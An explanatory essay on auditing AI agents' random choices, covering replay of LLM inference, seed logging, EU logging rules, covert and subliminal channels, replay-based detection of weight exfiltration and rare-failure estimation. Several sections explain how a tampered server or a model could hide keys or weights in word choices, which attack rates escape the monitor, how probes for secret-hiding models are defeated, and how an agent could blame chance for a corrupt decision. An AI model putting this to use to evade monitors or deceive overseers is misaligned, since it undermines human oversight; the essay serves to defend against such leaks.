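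*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the varying order to the way servers batch requests. Servers handle requests from many users together and divide up the arithmetic according to the size of the batch. When there are few requests, the software may split one long sum among several cores of the graphics processor (GPU) that would otherwise stand idle. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers used to think the order varied because GPU cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but in the company's test, the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers came out identical 1,000 times in a row on one GPU. A model is batch-invariant if its output for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch.

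The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company made the arithmetic batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers were the same.

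Rounding rarely changes any one token, but an answer has many tokens. If it changed one token in 10,000, a 5,000-token answer would have a 39% chance of at least one change. The text after a changed token then tends to differ too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran the same requests alone and on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs hardly matched after the first difference.

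Many of these differences are only in the wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the load on a server, and the final answer changed for 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Agents can also act differently. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 requests that required a model to use a software tool, and changing the batch altered the tool call in two of them. A rate of about 1% would be easy to miss in testing, but an agent that makes 1,000 such calls a day would make about ten that an overseer might fail to reproduce.

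Checking which model produced a text doesn't require perfect replay. The overseer can feed the recorded text back into the model and compare the model's choice of next token with the recorded one at each position, so a rounding difference at one position doesn't carry over to later ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when they regenerated outputs with the same sampling settings. But if the overseer needs to know whether the agent would have released a payment, even one different token could give her the wrong answer.

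### What exact replay costs

Servers can avoid this variation by doing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, but this rules out some of the shortcuts that make them fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a small model on one GPU, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds in the first repeatable version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal.

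Later that month, LMSYS added a repeatable mode to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and reported an average slowdown of 34%. The mode also accepts a separate seed for each request, so answers repeat even when the temperature is above zero. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and for work that has to be reproducible.

One reason not to leave such a mode on is that it slows every request in the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

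LLM-42 generates text in the usual fast way and checks it afterwards. It recomputes recent tokens, typically 32 to 64 at a time, in a batch of fixed shape, where the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If one doesn't, it goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. Checking is fast because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. In more than half the requests, the system never had to go back. It skips the check for requests that don't need a repeatable answer.

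Two systems from November 2026 reduce the overhead further. Qi and colleagues' BlockLock keeps the shape of the batch constant. In one version, every request is padded to fill a row of fixed width, so the arithmetic for a protected request stays the same when the other requests in the batch change. This version took only 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, and was about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Commercial services use faster software than plain PyTorch, so the overhead there could be larger. The arithmetic is also guaranteed to stay the same only for one batch size on one particular setup.

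Qi and colleagues also found an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. On one type of GPU, a standard routine gave varying results even when a request ran alone, and they had to switch the routine off. An operator should therefore test a setup before promising that its runs can be replayed.

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, but outputs can still vary because the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routines in advance for the expected kind of traffic. On two models, each running on four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the existing deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Sampled answers with a recorded seed also stayed bit-for-bit identical when the batch changed.

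Going by these figures, speed no longer seems a good reason to give up exact replay, at least for a company that runs its own models and can tune the server. (Settings chosen for the wrong kind of traffic made Detent up to about four times slower.) But the replay still needs the same type of GPU, software version and settings as the original run. A company that rents its model needs the provider to offer a repeatable mode and to keep the old setup available for as long as someone might want to investigate. Mahale therefore wants each run's record to include the model version, the software, the hardware and whether the server was batch-invariant.

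### Draws from hardware

Even if the arithmetic can be reproduced exactly, the overseer needs the random draws to replay a run. If the agent took a number from thermal noise and nobody recorded it, no replay can recover it. In the bank account example, she would know only that the agent approved the domestic invoice, so the draw was below 0.6. From that she could work out only that a foreign account would have changed the decision with probability 0.1/0.6, or one in six.

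If the agent did record the number, the replay can read it from the log, like the text of the invoice, and the number's origin makes no difference. The 50 draws for an audit take up only 400 bytes at 64 bits each. Recording every draw the model's sampler makes can take far more space. An answer of 5,000 tokens needs about 40 kilobytes if the sampler uses one 64-bit number per token, but 2 gigabytes if it instead adds separate 32-bit noise to each of 100,000 possible tokens at every step. It makes more sense to take one 32-byte seed from the hardware at the start of a run and log that, because all the sampler's draws can be generated from it.

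A log of hardware draws also covers only the draws the agent made. If a changed input leads the agent to audit a 51st invoice, the log has no number for that choice, and the overseer has to make one up. A generator that computes each draw from a seed and a label can supply the missing number, and the overseer can check it against a committed seed.

The random number tool should itself log each number, along with the run, the step and the purpose of the draw. The log will still be incomplete if the agent can write a script that gets random numbers straight from the operating system. The company could run such scripts in a closed environment where all requests for random numbers, except those for keys and other lasting secrets, go through the tool.

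### Websites, payments and other agents

The record also has to include what the agent saw. Mahale wants it to contain the result of every search, file and tool call, with a timestamp, or at least a hash for verifying a stored copy. An overseer can then rerun the agent on the stored results instead of the live internet, where pages may have changed since the original run.

This works as long as the agent does what it did before. If the overseer changes an input, the agent may open a page it didn't open in the original run, and that page may have changed since. Other agents raise the same problem. If a supplier's agent negotiated the price, the company has a record of its replies but usually can't rerun it, so nobody can be sure how it would have answered a different offer.

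Some actions are not safe to repeat. Rerunning a payment, for example, would send the money twice. Mahale proposes that developers label every tool by whether repeating it is harmless, reversible or dangerous. The replay software should refuse to run the dangerous tools and record each refusal, so that a reader knows which parts of the run are missing.

The overseer can avoid some of these problems by changing one step and keeping all the later actions the same. This shows the step's direct effect, but the resulting run may be one the agent would rarely produce. In the four-step example, if she swaps a favourable record for an unfavourable one and keeps the favourable final action, the agent would produce that combination one time in ten.

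Mahale has tested these methods only on small artificial examples, and has published a plan for an experiment on a working system but has not run it. There is therefore much stronger evidence for exact replay of a stored run than for any answer about what an agent would have done instead.

### Promising to be repeatable

Zhou proposes that agents declare in advance how repeatable their output is. Each agent would carry a digital certificate that lists its model and tools and specifies one of three guarantees: identical output, output that is similar enough by a stated measure, or no guarantee. An agent with no guarantee would drop one level of trust and lose access to some passwords and accounts.

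Not every model repeats its answers closely enough to support the stronger promises. Zhou compared repeated answers from nine models from seven providers, character by character, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou could set a threshold of 0.98 for code but had to lower it to 0.10 for ordinary prose. A threshold of 0.10 is too low to be useful on its own. Answers from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so a typical substitute would pass. Zhou later combined four measures of similarity to make the test stricter.

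Passing replay checks limits how different a substituted model can be. If a substitute's answers would fail the check on a fraction ε of prompts, its chance of passing n randomly chosen checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that to 1% gives

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

After 50 successful checks, the overseer can be 99% confident that the substitute would fail on no more than about 9% of such prompts, and after 500 checks on no more than 0.9%. These limits apply to the number of prompts, not the amount of money involved, so the 9% could include every payment above €100,000. A company would do better to replay all of its largest payments and a random sample of the rest.

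Repeatability also matters more for agents early in a chain. Suppose one agent reads the invoices and passes a summary to a second agent, which decides what to pay. If nobody can replay the first agent, a perfect replay of the second shows only that it handled the summary correctly, and the summary might be false. Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models early in such a chain, or having a person check the work after any agent that can't be replayed.

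### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems, but it won't require the logs to allow a replay. High-risk systems include those that judge whether a person is creditworthy, but probably not an agent that picks supplier invoices for audit.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the rule, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention seeds, random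 draws or server settings, so a bank could apparently comply without recording any of them.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

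For more than a year, companies will have to explain decisions and investigate serious incidents without any duty under the Act to have kept the logs. According to Mahale, people have had a right since August 2026 to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that harms them. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system reached its output. Providers must also investigate serious incidents, and they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until they have informed the authorities.

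A European standard on logging may eventually add some detail. A draft was open for comment until August 2026, but its text isn't public. The retention periods may be a bigger obstacle to replay. Companies have to keep the technical description of a high-risk system for ten years, but its logs for as little as six months. Someone who challenges a refused loan after eight months could find that the bank no longer has a record of what its agent did.

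## How much can be hidden in random choices

An overseer who can replay an agent's run can also check whether its random choices conceal a message. Suppose the auditing agent publishes its list of 50 invoice numbers. Their order makes no difference to the audit, so someone who has tampered with the agent's software could use it to send a message to an accomplice. There are about 2²¹⁴ ways to order 50 numbers, so the order could carry up to 214 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Sorting the numbers from lowest to highest removes this possibility without affecting the audit.

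The choice of invoices can hide even more, about 282 bits, if the agent draws from a hardware source of randomness. Both are covert channels, which pass information through something not meant to carry it. The audit scheme with a shared seed closes the invoice channel, because only one selection matches the seed.

### Entropy as a limit

A hidden message of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible messages, and the receiver can tell them apart only if each leads to a different output. To avoid detection, the sender must also produce each output about as often as an honest system would. The message therefore can't be longer, on average, than the entropy of the honest output.

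A choice between "approve", "audit" and "defer" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can hide up to about 1.5 bits. If the model is 99% sure of a token and there is only one alternative, the choice can hide only up to 0.08 bits. A thousand tokens with one bit of entropy each can hide at most about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

A sender who doesn't mind looking odd can exceed this limit. If a model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, an arbitrary token can carry 17 bits, but the text would be gibberish. Better statistical tests may not detect a message that stays within the limit, so reducing the entropy is a more dependable defence. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved in 2002 that if one-way functions exist, a hidden message can come close to the limit (measured in min-entropy) and still escape any efficient test.

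How much can be hidden depends on how uncertain the overseer is about what the output should have been. Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to prevent hidden messages, because a tampered server can ignore the setting. But if a committed seed determines every token and the overseer can replay the run exactly, she can detect even one changed token, which leaves no room for a hidden message. If rounding leaves two plausible values for 2% of the tokens, 1,000 tokens can carry at most 20 hidden bits.

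### Prisoners, treaties and signatures

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden carries their letters but reads every one, and will punish them if he sees anything in code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

The idea came from work on arms control. Under a ban on nuclear tests, one country might place instruments in another to detect explosions. The owner needs to know that the host has not faked the readings, so the instruments add an authentication code to each message. The host needs to know that the messages contain only the readings, so it gets a key to decrypt them. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) points out that the host can check only that each message decrypts to the expected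 reading. If several coded messages decrypt to the same reading, the instruments can choose among them to send the owner information that the host never sees. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Digital signatures turned out to have plenty of room for a subliminal channel. In the two randomised schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message takes up three times as many bits as the message alone. One third of the bits carry the message and another third protect against forgery. The remaining third come from the signer's random choice, and can secretly carry as much information as the message itself. The mathematician John Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but the other had the same spare capacity. Yvo Desmedt later designed signatures that provably contain no subliminal channel, and suggested using them for treaty verification and messages between banks.

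### Encryption that leaks its own key

Encryption software can use the same kind of freedom against its owner. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies what happens if an intelligence agency replaces a program's encryption code with its own. The agency wants to read the messages without anyone noticing the replacement, so the encrypted messages must still decrypt normally.

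Many encryption methods start each message with a random value, often 128 bits long. The standard may require the value to be random, but nobody can tell from the outside whether it is. Bellare and colleagues proved that in a large class of randomised methods, including ones in wide use, the replacement code can use this freedom to reveal the user's key to the agency, and that even a user who knows her own key can't detect the difference. The researchers call the underlying problem "the danger of choice".

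An AI agent has a similar freedom if it makes up a random reference number for every letter it sends. A 128-bit reference number has room for an entire key, and a well-encrypted key looks like random bits. The company can avoid the problem by numbering its letters in order or by having a separate program supply the numbers.

Bellare and colleagues' remedy is to use encryption methods in which only one encrypted message is valid for a given key, text and position in the conversation. Replacement code must then either produce the same message as the genuine code or produce one that fails to decrypt properly. Using the position stops an eavesdropper from noticing when somebody sends the same text twice, which randomness used to do.

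### When a deterministic signature helps

*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) reports a similar result for digital signatures. In a broad class of signature schemes, a single random bit per signature is enough for tampered software to leak the secret key over many signatures. Schemes in which each message has only one valid signature resist this attack, and some of them are fast and well established.

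Making the software deterministic does not automatically give this protection. Some signature schemes have many valid signatures for each message, and the software is supposed to pick one by a fixed calculation from the secret key. Someone checking the signature with the public key can confirm that it is valid, but not that it came from this calculation. Ateniese and colleagues note that their attacks still work against some such schemes.

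Similarly, if an operator promises that an AI agent generates all its random draws from a seed, the promise limits covert messages only if the overseer can recompute the draws or check a proof that they were computed correctly, which verifiable random functions provide.

Even unique outputs don't protect against tampered software that behaves perfectly until it receives a secret trigger, then prints the key. Testers would almost certainly never try the trigger. Ateniese and colleagues therefore also consider a separate program that checks every signature before it is sent. The program replaces each valid signature with a fresh, equally valid one, and shuts down permanently if it ever sees an invalid one. This works even if the signing software has been completely taken over, provided the signature scheme allows such replacement and nobody has tampered with the checking program.

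Bellare and colleagues also leave out timing, which software could use to pass information by delaying some messages slightly. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no encryption scheme by itself is safe against an attacker who can both replace the code and steal keys.

### Replaying a server's answers

A language model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be the most valuable secret of the company that runs it. The company can restrict most connections out of a data centre, but its servers still have to send answers to customers. Somebody who takes control of a server could smuggle out the weights a little at a time through the choice of words in those answers.

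*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) builds on a 2025 defence that uses replay. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the answers and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. An honest server's output sometimes differs from the replay because of rounding, so the check also estimates how plausible each difference is. A token is "safe" if rounding could easily explain it. Otherwise, it is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if it isn't.

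Tests of the 2025 defence covered four models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the defence limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the tokens could carry. If a server sends out a terabyte of text a day, an attacker who could use all of that capacity would need one day to steal a terabyte of weights, while an attacker limited to 0.5% of it would need 200 days.

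That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the defence, because an attacker who used the full capacity would be sending easily spotted gibberish. In fluent text with one bit of entropy per token, and about 17 bits of capacity, the theft would take about 17 days without replay, so replay slows it about twelvefold, not 200-fold. However, the 0.5% is an upper limit. It applies when the attacker has the seed, an outside accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities, and they use every opportunity the check allows.

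The designers put the false-positive rate below 0.01%, but this counts only honest tokens that the check labels dangerous. They allowed it to label up to another 0.5% of tokens suspicious. If tokens are treated as independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens has up to a 5% chance of at least one dangerous label and up to a 92% chance of at least one suspicious label. A company could investigate the dangerous labels one by one, but it would have to analyze the suspicious ones in aggregate.

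The trusted server can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. As with the invoice audit, the sample has to be unpredictable, so the overseer needs a secret source of random numbers to choose it. She also has to trust the logs and the replay server, and the method doesn't detect information hidden in the timing of answers.

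### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can make so few changes that no single answer looks suspicious. An alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token doesn't solve this. Over 250 honest answers, or about 70,000 tokens, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce about seven false alarms. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the 2025 labels this way, the alarm went off in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by an attacker without the seed, because all the tokens he changed were among the model's top choices. The 2025 designers had not proposed this alarm, and left each company to decide how to combine the labels.

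Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine the evidence into a score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer. The score depends on how close the two leading tokens were wherever the answer differs from the replay, because rounding is a likely explanation when they were nearly tied and an unlikely one when they were far apart. In their tests of honest servers, between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one difference, but differences where the tokens were far apart were rare.

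Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a difference at a gap above some threshold. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − 0.1),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ, which controls the size of the step, from earlier answers only. At the largest value the method allows here, λ = 5, an answer with a wide-gap difference multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. For an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. Four answers in a row with wide-gap differences would take it from 1 to about 915.

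The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A score that never goes below zero and has no tendency to rise has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value. The actual monitor averages seven such scores with different thresholds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rates, so the chance that an honest server ever sets off the alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to measure the honest rates. A new type of customer or a software update could require new measurements.

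### How much still gets through

The results depend mostly on whether the attacker has the seed. Without it, he can't tell which token the replay will produce or where the near-ties are, so he changes some tokens where the gap is wide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four models, with 1,000 sequences of answers for each. The monitor caught the attack in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms.

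Even that may be too late to protect a small secret. These attacks had an estimated capacity of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. At the average answer length in the tests, roughly 130 to 740 bits could have leaked before the median alarm, enough for a 128-bit key but only a tiny fraction of a model's weights.

An attacker who has the seed can limit his changes to near-ties, where they look like rounding. When he sent 0.026 bits per token on the larger of the two Qwen models, the monitor still caught him in every sequence, after a median of 85 answers. At 0.010 bits per token, it caught him in only 5.6% of sequences. On the smaller Qwen model, it caught nothing within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, he could send a 128-bit key in about 4,200 tokens, or around 15 answers, and about 2,100 bits in 250 answers.

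The second Qwen model was harder to monitor because its honest answers differed from the replay in 1.65% of tokens, compared with 0.55% for the first. An operator who makes replay more exact therefore also reduces how much an attacker can hide. The table compares how many tokens an attacker would need for a small secret and a large one. The middle two rows assume one bit of entropy per token and the undetected rate of 0.030 bits.

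| What the overseer can check | Tokens to leak a 128-bit key | Tokens to leak a terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and gibberish is acceptable | 8 | 470 billion |
| Only that the text looks normal | 128 | 8 trillion |
| Replay with rounding differences, when the attacker has the seed | 4,200 | 260 trillion |
| Exact replay of every token from a committed seed | Impossible | Impossible |

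Slowing a leak therefore works much better for weights than for passwords and keys. An agent that never sees a key can't leak it, so the company should keep keys in a separate service that uses them on the agent's behalf.

Keeping the seed away from the server would also help. A separate component could hold the seed and make the draws, so someone who took over the part of the server that runs the model would be in the weaker position. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't rely on this in their harder test, since an attacker who controls the whole server may also find the seed. Their attacks also needed an accomplice who could see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some companies don't give customers these probabilities, which blocks these attacks, but a slower one might work from the text alone.

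Replay also depends on who picked the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that a seed chosen by the sender can carry a short message. This is why the agent should not choose the seed alone, and why the audit scheme adds the overseer's secret B.

### When the model itself hides something

All these checks compare what the server sent with what the model would have produced. They can catch a server that has been taken over, but not a model that hides information, whether or not somebody trained it to. The replay runs the same model on the same prompt, so it produces the same hidden message.

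Suppose the auditing agent has read a confidential bank balance and words a letter to a supplier in a way that reveals the balance. The replay matches token for token, and the overseer correctly concludes that nobody interfered with the server. Committing to the seed does not prevent the leak, because the message is in the probabilities the model gives each word. A model at temperature zero could do the same without any random draws.

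Detecting such a model is still an open problem. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that simple tests of a model's internal activity can reveal that it has been trained to hide secrets. But *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes training that makes such tests largely fail, and reports that output statistics can't distinguish these models from ordinary retrained ones.

A company can still limit how much the agent gets to choose. If the letter to a supplier is a standard form with an invoice number and a date, its wording can't carry a hidden message, but the agent's decisions still might. If the agent can approve, audit or defer each of 1,000 invoices as it likes, its decisions can carry about 1,585 bits. If a written rule settles 950 of them, the other 50 can carry about 79 bits. Letting a separate program draw the invoices for audit, as in the earlier scheme, means the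 model no longer chooses which invoices to audit.

When the agent has to write freely, a second program could reword its messages before they go out. American postal censors rephrased telegrams by hand during the Second World War in case the wording was a signal. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Rewording can also change the meaning of a contract or a technical instruction. It doesn't remove information hidden in the facts themselves, such as which supplier the agent writes to or what price it offers.

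## How to test and audit choices made by chance

An agent that hides nothing may still do something harmful once in 10,000 runs because of an unlucky random draw. To find out how often this happens, an overseer has to run the agent many times, and rarer actions require more runs.

### Actions too rare to see

Suppose an agent sends a payment to the wrong account with probability p. The probability that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 wrong payments in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

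Large services reach such numbers quickly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a reply with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about 2,500 times a day.

A single answer per prompt can be very misleading, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put each of 313 harmful requests to five small models, once with the sampler always taking the top token and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests in the single run, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over the 10,000 runs. For Olmo 3 7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

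The chance of seeing a harmful answer depends on the wording of a request as well as the number of attempts. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings.

### Making rare failures common

Seeing about ten examples of a one-in-100,000 failure takes a million ordinary runs. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each bad answer. Each bad answer then counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. If 50 of 500 answers are bad, the estimated failure rate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. In practice, each answer has its own correction, which is the original model's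 probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. It requires access to the model's weights, so most companies that rent their model can't use it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model to make the failure more common and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested the method on two small models, using events whose true probability they could establish separately. In their simplest tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

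If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the real model does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may give no sign of it. Yang and colleagues also tried a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which searches for unusual outputs by changing existing ones a little at a time. It found no examples of events they knew to have probabilities below about one in 100,000, so an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

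Liu and colleagues leave the model as it is and change which answers get finished. Say the software starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them partway through. Ten seem likely to turn out bad. The software fills 50 places with copies of those ten, each with a weight of 0.002, and the other 50 with answers picked from the remaining 90, each with a weight of 0.018. The two groups still have total weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but half the computing goes to the suspicious answers. After a few such rounds, the total weight of the bad answers is the estimate of how often the model produces one. This estimate is right on average even if the software is poor at spotting bad answers early, though individual estimates then vary more.

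### Forecasting from a small test

These methods give the failure rate for one prompt at a time, but an agent in use will meet prompts that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of those will be. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt brings out a particular bad behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extend it.

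On that scale, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

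Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same information. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, which can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one is almost certain.

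The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will meet later, and even a fair sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose the auditing agent misreads invoices in a currency that only one invoice in 5,000 uses. A test set of 1,000 invoices has an 82% chance of containing none in that currency, and the scores of ordinary invoices may not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

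Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large remainder, measure the error in using the test set to predict the worst results in the remainder, and train the model to reduce that error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On toxic prompts, with a gentler version of the training, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The large set has to include the rare inputs, so the training probably can't help with kinds of input that nobody has collected.

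OpenAI has tested a more direct approach, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. After release, they compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but it did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. It would not be expected to detect a new problem that occurs in fewer than about three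 replies in 100,000. A company could test an auditing agent in the same way on last year's invoices.

### Blaming the draw

Even a precise failure rate doesn't establish what happened in a particular case. Suppose an agent's rule lets a certain kind of doubtful invoice through 5% of the time, and one gets through. If the agent took its random number from a hardware source and nobody logged it, the operator can always attribute the decision to chance. The outcome is only weak evidence of corruption. If one agent in 1,000 is corrupt and always approves such invoices, one approval raises the probability that the agent is corrupt from 0.1% to about 2%.

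If the rule gives an action zero probability, a single occurrence proves that the rule was broken. A company can therefore forbid the worst actions outright and let an agent choose at random only when every option is acceptable.

A dispute in New Jersey shows how long suspicion can last when people can check only the outcomes. Nicholas Caputo, the clerk of Essex County, drew lots to decide which party got the preferred first line on the ballot. In August 1984 the Democrats won it for the 40th time in 41 draws. Any voter could watch, and according to an opinion in *Mochary v. Caputo*, nobody who attended the draw complained about how he conducted it. New Jersey Globe's *The man with the golden arm* quotes Justice Robert Clifford, who put the odds of such a record at about one in fifty billion. But in 1985 the Supreme Court of New Jersey treated the dispute as moot because the election was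 over. A similar complaint led to another lawsuit almost 40 years later, according to Raw Story's *Republican sues over ‘statistical impossibility’ of NJ Democrats’ winning streak*.

The Democrats' 40 wins in 41 draws are overwhelming evidence that the draws as a whole were not fair, but they don't show which draws were rigged, because fair draws would have given the Democrats about 20 wins anyway. With the shared-seed scheme, an overseer can check a single draw. Suppose an agent lets an invoice through and says it did so by chance, which should happen only when the draw is below 0.05. If the overseer recomputes the draw as 0.62, the agent's explanation is false. If the draw is 0.03, the explanation holds, although the overseer may still think that 5% was the wrong probability.

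Sometimes the draw must stay secret even afterwards. Statistical agencies add random noise to published counts so that readers can't work out any one person's answers, a technique called differential privacy. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that a dishonest official could falsify a count and blame the noise. The official has "a perfect alibi" because publishing the noise to reveal the fraud would also expose people's answers.

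A publisher who adds random noise to a count can prove that the noise was drawn honestly without revealing it. The publisher first commits to a long list of secret bits and proves that each is 0 or 1. Public coin tosses then decide which bits to flip, and the number of ones at the end is the noise. The publisher can't choose that number because the tosses come after the commitment, and the public can't work it out because the original bits stay secret. The commitments can be added together, so anyone can check the published count against them. An AI agent that must hide its draws from auditors could use a similar proof.

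### How many draws an audit needs

Without a reproducible draw or such a proof, an auditor has only frequencies to go on. Suppose an operator promises that his agent gives each contract to one of two firms with equal probability, but it really favours the first firm 55% of the time. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest agent and an 80% chance of catching this one. To tell a rate of p₁ from a promised rate of p₀, the auditor needs about

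n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

draws, which here comes to about 780. An honest agent would give the first firm about 390 of these contracts, and 95% of the time the number would be within 27 of that. The biased agent would average about 430.

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of draws needed to detect it. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 19,600 draws. Foster ran 120 trials of each commercial model at a stated probability of 50%, enough to reliably detect only errors of about 13 percentage points or more.

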